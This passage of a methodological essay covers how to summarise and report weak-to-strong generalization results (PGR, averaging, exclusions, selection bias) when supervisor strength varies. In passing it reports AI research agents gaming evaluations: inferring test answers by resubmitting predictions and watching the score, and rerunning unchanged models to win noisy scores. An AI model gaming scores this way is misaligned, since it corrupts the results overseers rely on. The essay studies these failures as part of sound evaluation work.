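The average of ratios can err in either direction. In an easier test, where the probes trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty, logistic regression on contrast pairs scored 1.54 on the authors dataset instead of −2.76. The average of ratios was then 0.95, higher than the reported 0.89.

Averaging PGR over more tasks does not necessarily help either. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011), a paper on measuring ratios by mass spectrometry, shows that an average of sample ratios has the same expected value as a single ratio, so averaging does not remove bias. In the earlier example of a near-peer supervisor, opposite one-point errors in the ceiling gave an average PGR of 67% instead of 50%. A thousand tasks with such errors, half in each direction, would still average 67%. The ratio of averages would be 50%, because the errors cancel before the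 division.

### Wide gaps dominate the ratio of averages

The ratio of averages is itself a weighted average of the separate PGRs, with each task's gap as its weight:

Σ gain / Σ gap = Σ (gap × PGR) / Σ gap

The average gap in the quirky-model study is 0.34, so squaring has about 15% of the total weight, modular addition (with a gap of 0.12) about 3%, and capitals about 1%. With equal weights, each would have 9%.

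The squaring task has a wide gap partly because its floor is an AUROC of 0.26, far below chance. Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, so a probe that learned his labels ranks many correct statements below incorrect ones. The task's weight therefore depends on how misleading Bob's rule is, which has little to do with how important the task is.

The choice of summary matters even when all the scores are exact. Suppose one task has a gap of 40 points and a PGR of 20%, while four others each have a gap of 5 points and a PGR of 80%.

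| Summary | Combined PGR |
|---|---|
| Median | 80% |
| Average of ratios | 68% |
| Ratio of averages | 40% |
| Average weighted by the square of the gap | 24% |
| Average after dropping gaps below 10 points | 20% |

Each of these figures is calculated correctly. The ratio of averages is the share of all the available points that the student gained. The average of ratios is the share it gained on a typical task. Yule's observation about death rates applies here too. Weights make no difference if all the ratios are equal, and any single figure is of questionable value if they are very different. For these five tasks, the most useful summary is probably that the method worked well on four and badly on the one where the student had the most to gain.

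### Medians, weights and other averages

Burns and colleagues took the median PGR across their 22 language datasets. One extreme PGR can't move a median far, and in the quirky-model study the medians are close to the ratios of averages. But Burns and colleagues' graphs also show median accuracies, and the median W, S and C can come from three different datasets, so a reader who calculates PGR from them may not get the median PGR.

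A median also ignores a lot of information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examines the same problem for agents that learn by trial and error, whose scores researchers also rescale to compare tasks. It points out that an agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without affecting its median, and that establishing an improvement with medians takes many runs. It recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores from all runs and tasks together. Leaving out CRC's two highest and two lowest datasets, a rough equivalent, gives 0.52. The interquartile mean works only if the tasks with tiny gaps are few enough to fall in the discarded quarters.

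*SACHI* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, reports the mean, median, interquartile mean and "optimality gap" of its scores. These scores resemble PGR, with the worst comparison method as the floor and the best as the ceiling. The optimality gap is the average distance of scores below 1, with scores above 1 counted as 1. It would give little protection against a near-zero denominator, since a single PGR of −23.80 would enter that average as 24.80.

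Weighting by precision is the standard approach when several measurements estimate the same quantity. Each PGR gets a weight of one over its variance. If the accuracies are about equally precise on every task, this weight is roughly proportional to the gap squared. The squaring task would then count about 22 times as much as modular addition, compared with nearly 5 times in the ratio of averages.

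Calculating these weights from each task's own noisy PGR gives less weight to tasks that happened to score badly, because the variance formula contains PGR. If W, S and C have equal variances, the formula gives a variance about nine times as large at a PGR of −200% as at 50% for the same gap. Using one common PGR in all the weights avoids this problem.

Precision weighting makes most sense if the true PGR is the same on every task, which it rarely is. Meta-analysts, who combine the results of separate studies, handle this by adding the variance between true values to each measurement's own variance before calculating the weight. If true PGRs differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a task measured to within a standard error of 5 points gets 1.2 times the weight of one measured to 10 points, rather than 4 times, and 24 times the weight of one measured to 100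 points, rather than 400 times. Tasks with reasonable gaps therefore count about equally, and tasks with tiny gaps hardly count. This method seems best for estimating performance on a typical task, but it requires enough tasks to estimate how much their true PGRs differ.

A geometric mean, unlike an ordinary average, is high only when a method works on every task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. They measured improvement on each benchmark as a fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They then combined three to five benchmarks by geometric mean, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero overall. Fractions of 80%, 80% and 5% have a geometric mean of 32% and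 an ordinary average of 55%. But one noisy benchmark can also reduce a good method's score to zero, so the choice of benchmarks matters a great deal.

### Leaving tasks out

When EleutherAI repeated the language experiments of Burns and colleagues in 2024, it started with 25 datasets and excluded four, three about ethics and one of science questions, because all three models had AUROCs above 0.999 on them. The gaps between the models were therefore smaller than 0.001, too small for a meaningful PGR. The exclusion rule didn't favour a high or a low PGR, because it required all three models to be nearly perfect.

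EleutherAI also disclosed that it had cut some extremely low PGRs off a graph of its probe experiments. The visible points therefore make the methods look better than they were. The cut didn't help EleutherAI's case, since it concluded that the probes performed poorly, but the number and values of the missing points would have been useful.

Comparing two training methods doesn't require a combined PGR. EleutherAI tested the extra confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to the training objective, and it did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 remaining datasets. Both methods had the same supervisor and ceiling on each dataset, so this count doesn't depend on the size of the gaps. A paired t-test, which uses the sizes of the differences, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.135. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only their ranks, gave 0.079. A sign test, which uses only the count of 16 wins,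 would give 0.013. The confidence term probably helps on most datasets, but its losses seem to have been larger than its typical win.

Most exclusions are less clear-cut than excluding a set of perfect scores. In the quirky-model study, dropping the "authors" dataset raises CRC's average of ratios from −2.05 to −0.30, and also dropping "capitals" raises it to 0.60. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing these numbers could report either average.

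Even a cut-off chosen in good faith biases the average PGR if it is applied to a noisy gap. A task is more likely to pass when the ceiling is measured too high or the supervisor's score too low, and the same errors affect its PGR. Suppose that on every task the supervisor truly scores 88%, the student 89% and the ceiling 90%, so the true PGR is 50%, and that researchers drop any task with a measured gap below 2 points. If the measured ceiling is off by −1, 0 or +1 point, equally often, the remaining tasks have an average PGR of about 42%. If the supervisor's score has those errors instead, the average is about 58%.

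| Score with the error | Average of ratios, all tasks | Ratio of averages, all tasks | Average of ratios after dropping | Ratio of averages after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 61% | 50% | 42% | 40% |
| W | 39% | 50% | 58% | 60% |

The ratio of averages was correct until the researchers dropped the unreliable tasks. If W and C are equally noisy, the two biases partly cancel, and for small errors the remaining bias pulls PGR towards 50%. A method with a true PGR of 10% then looks better than it is, and one with a true PGR of 90% looks worse.

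An instrumental-variable estimate, which economists use to measure cause and effect without an experiment, is also one noisy difference divided by another. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) examines the case where researchers know the true sign of the denominator and keep only estimates whose denominator passes some cut-off. The bias of the median estimate is smallest when the cut-off is zero, which tests only the sign and roughly halves the bias. This result is about a single estimate, so it doesn't justify dropping negative gaps before averaging over tasks, but it is evidence that a stricter cut-off isn't always safer.

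Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing which tasks to include before seeing the scores that will go into PGR. They can base the choice on gaps from earlier experiments, or measure the gap on one set of test items and calculate PGR on another. Using separate items doesn't remove the noise from training, so the first measurement should also use different training runs. If neither option is possible, dividing the average gain by the average gap across all tasks is safer than averaging PGR over only the selected tasks.

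Chen and colleagues set rules of this kind. They admitted a benchmark for a given model only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 and the benchmark had at least 25 separately graded items. Their ceiling is a perfect score, which has no measurement error, so the upper limit guarantees a measured gap of at least 0.1. The minimum of 25 items is lenient, since a baseline of 0.9 would then have a standard error of 0.06, but their benchmarks averaged about 200 items. For each kind of behaviour, they also chose the model with the most room to improve. A model can seem to have a lot of room because it scored low by chance, so they would need to measure its baseline again before using it in the fraction.

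### The best of many runs

Suppose researchers try 100 versions of a training method that all have the same true PGR, and their measured PGRs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest measured PGR will be about 12 points above the true PGR on average.

| Equally good runs | Average excess of the best score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
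| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |

When choosing among runs, only errors that differ between them matter. A ceiling measured too low raises every run's PGR and gives none of them an advantage. The size of the gap still matters, because a chance gain in accuracy raises PGR more when the gap is small. If the student's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 runs overstates its PGR by 12.5 percentage points when the gap is 20 points and by 50 when the gap is 5.

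The excess is smaller if some methods really are better than others. If true PGRs have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is still 5, the highest score among 100 methods will overstate that method's true PGR by about 5.6 points, and its true PGR will be about 22 points above the average. Trying many methods is therefore a good way to find a better one, but the winning score will tend to overstate how good it is.

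Wen and colleagues' AI agents ran a long, well-equipped search, with each training run taking less than two hours. The two Qwen models, of half a billion and 4 billion parameters, had a substantial performance gap, and the supervisor was better than random, which avoided the problems at both extremes of supervisor strength. Selection was still a problem because the agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions and receive a PGR for each. Wen and colleagues admit that in effect "our test set is a validation set", meaning data for choosing between methods rather than for a final measurement.

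Besides picking lucky seeds, the agents found a way to infer the correct answers from the score. An agent changed its prediction for one test item and resubmitted, and if PGR rose, the new prediction was right. The agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work, because the agents budgeted their submissions under looser limits. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

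Luck can't plausibly explain the whole rise from 0.23, the human researchers' best result, to 0.97. If 1,000 runs were all equally good at 0.23, the best would be expected to score 0.97 only if the standard error were about 23 percentage points, far more than one would expect with a wide gap. The 0.23 was also the best of several tuned methods, though from many fewer attempts. The best method's scores on new tasks are better evidence, since even the lower one, 0.47 on coding, was about double the human result there. The second transferred method reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on coding, apparently because it relied on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were weaker there. The researchers allowed some tuning on the new tasks, so these scores may also be slightly too high.

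A method that had scored 0.78 in the search was less successful on a production model. Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, and the best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Because this was the best of the configurations they tried, the true improvement may be even smaller. They suspect that their way of getting the model's own judgements was too simple, so the trial doesn't show that the method can't work at that scale.

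Chen and colleagues, whose agents also tried to improve a score, separated the stages of selection more carefully. The agents worked on one set of benchmarks, and the researchers chose among the leading methods using another benchmark that the agents had never seen. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another over several turns of conversation, only for the final test and not to select methods. The chosen methods still beat the untrained models on almost every kind of behaviour.

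They also found agents rerunning unchanged models in the hope that noise would raise their scores. This accounted for 26 of the 39 methods they flagged for cheating, out of 1,601 in total. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

Averaging over several searches doesn't remove this kind of bias. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the distance to a perfect score in one search and 85% on average over several. But each search contributes the best of roughly 150 methods, so the 85% is an average of maximums. Anthropic compares this average of the agents' best results with the average for six ideas from human researchers, which was 20%. The gap is much smaller when the best methods are compared, with the agents' top method performing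 20% better than the top human proposal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and that the comparison isn't direct because the humans couldn't revise their ideas.

Human researchers make the same kind of choices, but more slowly. Burns and colleagues checked student accuracy against correct labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of this, they tuned their settings on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets, and kept the full GPT-4 model and the other 14 datasets for later. Their headline medians include all 22, so more than a third of the datasets behind those medians had influenced the methods. A separate median for the other 14 would have shown whether this changed the results.

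The most reliable correction is to retrain the winning method with new seeds and test it on items that weren't used to choose it. The score from a single rerun may be noisy, but the search doesn't bias it upward as long as the researchers report it whatever the result. Repeating the rerun until the score is good would bring the bias back.

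## What to report when supervisor strength varies

Retraining the winning method gives a fairer score, but researchers comparing supervisors still have to choose which measure to use. The common measures can each rank a different supervisor first, even when they are all calculated from the same three accuracies.

### A worked sweep

In an invented experiment, six supervisors of different strengths each label training data for a fresh copy of the same strong model. The ceiling is 90% and the test has 1,000 items. The standard errors account only for variation from the choice of test items and assume the errors in the three scores are independent.

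| W | S | Gain | Shortfall | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 60% | 8 | 30 | 21% | 5 |
| 60% | 72% | 12 | 18 | 40% | 6 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 50% | 8 |
| 80% | 86% | 6 | 4 | 60% | 13 |
| 86% | 88.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 62.5% | 31 |
| 89% | 89.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 119 |

The students' accuracy rises all the way down the table, while gain peaks with the 60% supervisor and PGR with the 86% one. If the scores were exact, each measure would be the right answer to a different question:

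| Measure | Formula | Best supervisor in the sweep | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | S | 89% | Which supervisor produces the best student? |
| Gain | S − W | 60% | How much better is the student than its supervisor? |
| Shortfall | C − S | 89% | How much accuracy would correct labels add? |
| Error ratio | (1 − S) / (1 − W) | 70% | How large is the student's error rate relative to its supervisor's? |
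| PGR | (S − W) / (C − W) | 86% | What share of the available improvement did the student obtain? |

The 60% supervisor would be a poor choice despite its large gain, because its student scores 72%, 8 points below the 80% supervisor itself.

The peak in PGR isn't reliable. If the 86% supervisor's student had answered five fewer items correctly, PGR would have been 50% and the peak would have moved to the 80% supervisor. Reducing PGR's standard error to 10 percentage points would take about 9,600 test items for the 86% supervisor and about 141,000 for the 89% supervisor.

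The standard error of the gain shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.4 as the supervisor gets stronger, because accuracies near 90% vary less between samples than accuracies near 50%. But 1,000 items are still too few to establish where the gain peaks. The gain is 2 points larger with the 60% supervisor than with the 70% one, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 3 points.

### Accuracy, with the supervisor and ceiling on the same graph

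The safest graph plots S against W, with a diagonal line where S equals W and a horizontal line at C. A student's height above the diagonal is its gain, and its distance below the horizontal line is its shortfall. The graph also allows comparisons that PGR alone does not show, such as that the student of the 70% supervisor in the sweep is as accurate as the 80% supervisor.

Both lines are necessary because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the student improved on its labels. Student accuracy would rise from 52% to 89% even if every student copied its supervisor perfectly. At the near-chance end, the graph should also mark chance and the zero-shot baseline. At the near-peer end, the points and lines nearly overlap, which correctly reflects how little the experiment can distinguish there.

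Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, calculated PGR and then decided against using it. They had three small models supervise Llama2-70b on maths problems. Their method first prompts the student with four of the supervisor's worked solutions and has it answer every training problem. The student then trains only on problems where its answer matches the supervisor's. These are the best results from this stage on GSM8K, with a ceiling of about 72% (inferred from the published PGRs):

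| Supervisor | W | S | Gain | Shortfall | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 60.1% | 34.9 | 11.8 | 75% | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 63.8% | 29.9 | 8.2 | 79% | 4 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 68.4% | 8.9 | 3.6 | 71% | 13 |

Yang and colleagues used test accuracy in the main text and put PGR in an appendix, writing that its variations across supervisors "do not provide meaningful insights". They were right about these students. Accuracy rises by 8 points from the weakest supervisor to the strongest, while PGR rises and then falls by amounts that noise could easily explain.

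The lack of a trend in PGR is also informative, because it means the students recovered roughly three-quarters of the gap whichever model supervised them. This is hard to see from the accuracies. PGR may really have differed between supervisors when the student trained on all the supervisor's solutions without selection. It was 8% with Gemma and 22% with Llama2-7b, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors.

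The paper's results on MATH are a better argument for leaving PGR out. With Mistral as the supervisor, PGR was 19.05% for plain training and 28.57% for its method. The gap was only 21 of the 500 test questions, so these percentages, reported to two decimal places, represent gains of 4 and 6 questions.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports accuracy and PGR side by side, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student with two different supervisors. These are its results for plain training on SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage):

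| Dataset | Supervisor | W | S | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 13.2 | 46.0% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 4.3 | 44.8% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 4.8 | 21.4% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 2.2 | 21.2% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 1.0 | 3.9% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 1.9 | 17.6% |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, the better supervisor produced a student that was 9 or 10 points more accurate, but the student's gain over its supervisor fell by more than half. PGR barely changed, so someone who saw only PGR could miss both effects. On BoolQ, student accuracy, the gain and PGR all rose.

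The same experiments show that a method's measured effect can depend on the supervisor, so testing it with only one isn't enough. On BoolQ, the confidence term that Burns and colleagues introduced lowered the student's accuracy by 3.7 points with GPT-2 as the supervisor and raised it by 1.7 points with Qwen-1.8B.

### Gain and shortfall

Gain is the natural measure for deciding whether to replace a supervisor with its student, and calculating it doesn't require a ceiling model. Yang and colleagues ran one experiment on OlympicArena, a collection of very hard problems from several disciplines. The training questions had no answers, so they couldn't train a ceiling model. This ruled out PGR and shortfall, but they could still calculate the gain. The supervisor, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored 11.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter student reached 15.7% after training with their full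 method. The gain of 3.8 points is 12 questions out of 313 and has a standard error of 2.7 points. People supervising a superhuman model would also have no correct labels for training a ceiling model.

The gain is small when the supervisor is nearly as strong as the student, because there is little room to improve. When the supervisor performs near chance, the gain includes whatever the student could already do before training.

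Reporting a gain on one dataset can also hide a loss on another, so Le and colleagues subtract any loss on the original dataset from the gain on a new one. They tested SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer and the weak model then chooses the label. One Llama student trained this way beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on a new dataset but scored 15.67 points below it on the original, for a net score of −5.72.

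Shortfall measures what the lack of correct labels costs, and it has the advantage that researchers can split it into parts that add up. Le and colleagues do this for reward models tested on unfamiliar data, using their two ceilings, one from correct labels for the new dataset and one from correct labels for the original:

shortfall = (new-data ceiling − original-data ceiling) + (original-data ceiling − S)

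A student's shortfall can be split into the loss from moving to unfamiliar data and the loss from weak labels. For a Llama student trained plainly on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the two ceilings were 72.64% and 60.98%, and the student scored 54.42%, which is 18.22 points below the higher ceiling. The 11.66 points between the ceilings come from the change of data, and the remaining 6.56 come from the weak labels.

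Their averages over all the datasets and both model families, in points, were:

| Training method | Shortfall on original data | Shortfall on new data | Part due to change of data | Part due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence term | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

Correct labels for the original data would have removed only about a fifth of the plain students' shortfall on new data, so someone trying to improve these reward models should probably work on the change of data first. PGR is much harder to interpret on new data because it depends on which ceiling is used. The ANCHOR student trained on HelpSteer3 had a PGR of 102% on Anthropic Helpful with the original-data ceiling and 42% with the new-data ceiling.

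Le and colleagues still report PGR on the original data so that readers can compare their results with earlier work. The gains behind the extreme PGR values look ordinary when measured in points. For example, the gain that produced a PGR of 1,537.5% was slightly smaller than its standard error.

A small shortfall is weak evidence when the supervisor is close to the ceiling, because a student that copied the 89% supervisor in the sweep would have a shortfall of only 1 point. Shortfall also depends on the ceiling, so a less capable student model can have a smaller shortfall only because it would do worse when trained on correct labels.

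The theory of Li and Cai, in which the student inherits only part of the supervisor's error, gives shortfall a more precise meaning. In the simplest version of their model, measured in average squared error,

student's error = error with correct labels + inherited error

so the shortfall is exactly the error that the student inherits. In their example of two situations with equally accurate supervisors, the error with correct labels is 2. The students' errors of 3 and 6 therefore mean that they inherited 1 and 4, and their PGRs are 67% and −33%.

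Li and Cai rank supervisors by the student's own error, which is equivalent to ranking them by S. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. All their experiments are synthetic and their students learn by linear methods, so we don't yet know how often the two rankings disagree for language models.

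Beating the supervisor, beating the best available supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels are separate achievements, and none guarantees another. In the sweep, the student trained on the 60% supervisor's labels manages only the first. Reports should therefore include the accuracy of every available supervisor, even when the gain is the main result.

In their model, a student can also beat the ceiling without luck or poor tuning. Suppose a training method shrinks every prediction to half its label. If the true value is 1, a model trained on the correct label predicts 0.5. If the supervisor wrongly gives 2, the student predicts 1, which is correct, because the supervisor's error cancels the training method's bias. A negative shortfall like this is real, but the better remedy is to fix the training method.

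### Ratios of errors

The error ratio, (1 − S) / (1 − W), divides the student's error rate by the supervisor's. In the sweep it is 0.83, 0.70, 0.67, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.95, from the weakest supervisor to the strongest. Subtracting it from 1 gives (S − W) / (1 − W), which is PGR with the ceiling accuracy set to 100%.

The error ratio uses a fixed ceiling of 100%, which has no measurement error and doesn't depend on a training recipe. Its standard error therefore rises only from 0.04 with the 52% supervisor to 0.12 with the 89% one, while PGR's rises from 0.05 to 1.19 on the same scale. Correcting the accuracies for chance doesn't change the error ratio, because the correction multiplies both error rates by the same number.

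The disadvantage is that the ratio includes errors the strong model would make even without weak labels. A student that rose from 89% to the ceiling of 90% has an error ratio of 0.91, which looks like a near failure. On a task where the ceiling is far below 100%, the ratio will approach 1 as supervisors improve, however well the students learn. The ratio can also become unstable when the supervisor is almost perfect. If a supervisor makes 5 errors in 1,000, a student that makes 3 has a ratio of 0.6 and one that makes 7 has 1.4.

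The outperforming ratio of Dong and colleagues compares the student's errors with those of a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's correct labels. If B is that model's accuracy, the equivalent for accuracy scores is

outperforming ratio = (1 − B) / (1 − S)

A ratio below 1 means that training the strong model directly on the correct labels used to train the weak supervisor would have produced a better model with less computation. In the sweep, the student of the 80% supervisor scores 86% and has a PGR of 60%. If the strong model would have scored 88% after direct training, the ratio of the error rates is 12/14, or 0.86. Dong and colleagues use squared error instead and leave out the noise that no model could predict.

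This can happen even when weak-to-strong training works in the usual sense. In one simulation, the supervisor relied on 200 features and the student on 100. When the two sets overlapped little, the student beat both its supervisor and the directly trained model, provided there were enough weak labels and a moderate number of correct ones. When they overlapped heavily, the student beat only its supervisor.

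The ratio is less informative when researchers split their labelled data in half, as Burns and colleagues did. A strong model trained on the supervisor's half should then do about as well as the ceiling, so the ratio will be below 1 whenever the student clearly falls short.

When both models score near chance, the ratio can look good even though neither model is useful. For example, if the directly trained model scores 55% and the student 60%, the ratio is 1.13. When the supervisor is strong because it had many correct labels, the directly trained model will usually outperform the student. The ratio can therefore fall while the student improves, as Dong and colleagues found when they increased the number of correct labels.

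### When PGR is worth keeping

PGR is most useful for comparing tasks with different scales. Dong and colleagues tested their theory on age estimation, where they measured errors in squared years, and on image and sentiment classification. Averaging a gain in squared years with a gain in percentage points would be meaningless. PGR has no units, so researchers can at least compare the share of the gap that students recovered on each task.

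PGR is also useful when all the scores are accuracies but the gaps differ greatly, as they did between chess puzzles and reward modelling in the first experiments. It adds little when the gaps are similar. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for example, the three gaps with GPT-2 as the supervisor were between 22 and 29 points, and gain and PGR rank the datasets in the same order.

This argument doesn't apply to a sweep of supervisors on one task. The accuracies already share a scale, and dividing each gain by a different gap removes that shared scale. Reports of such a sweep should always include the accuracies, with PGR only as a supplement.

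### A reporting procedure

Researchers can report the sweep from the start of this section as follows. The ranges are 95% intervals, which again account only for uncertainty from the test items. The intervals for PGR are calculated with Fieller's method.

| W | S | Gain | Shortfall | PGR | Range for PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 60% | 8.0 ± 4.3 | 30.0 ± 3.6 | 21% | 10% to 31% |
| 60% | 72% | 12.0 ± 4.1 | 18.0 ± 3.3 | 40% | 28% to 51% |
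| 70% | 80% | 10.0 ± 3.8 | 10.0 ± 3.1 | 50% | 34% to 65% |
| 80% | 86% | 6.0 ± 3.3 | 4.0 ± 2.8 | 60% | 32% to 87% |
| 86% | 88.5% | 2.5 ± 2.9 | 1.5 ± 2.7 | – | −19% to 154% |
| 89% | 89.5% | 0.5 ± 2.7 | 0.5 ± 2.7 | – | every value |

The steps, in order, are:

1. **Give W, S and C for every supervisor.** State the number of test items, the chance level, the number of training seeds for each model and the standard deviation between seeds. Describe how the ceiling model trained, including any difference from the student's recipe. Plot S against W with the diagonal and the ceiling, and publish the item-by-item results.

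2. **Give the gain and the shortfall in points, with confidence intervals.** A real experiment should include the variation between seeds, which will make the intervals wider than those in the table. For supervisors close to the ceiling, these two measures will often be the only usable comparison.

3. **Give PGR only where the gap is clearly above zero.** A statistically significant gap isn't enough. The 86% supervisor's gap is 2.8 times its standard error, but the range for PGR includes everything from a harmful result to one far above the ceiling. A reasonable minimum is a gap of four standard errors. With equal errors in the three scores, a PGR of 50% then has an interval from about 1% to 99%, so a smaller gap provides almost no information about a middling score. Below the minimum, print the range without a single value.

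4. **State the exclusion rule and when it was chosen.** Choose it before seeing the scores, and keep the affected rows in the table with their accuracies. The four-standard-error minimum decides which single values to print and shouldn't decide which tasks enter an average. For a combined score, divide the average gain by the average gap over all the tasks chosen in advance.

5. **Report the baselines beside the student's score.** These are the zero-shot baseline, the shuffled-label control and, if the supervisor learned from correct labels, the strong model trained directly on them. A prompt with a few of the supervisor's own answers is another cheap and revealing comparison. In the GSM8K experiments of Yang and colleagues, Llama2-70b scored only 18% zero-shot, so it seemed to have little ability to begin with. With four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt it scored 56%, without any training.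 Four more carefully chosen solutions raised that to 64%, above the 60% of the best student trained with the original four.
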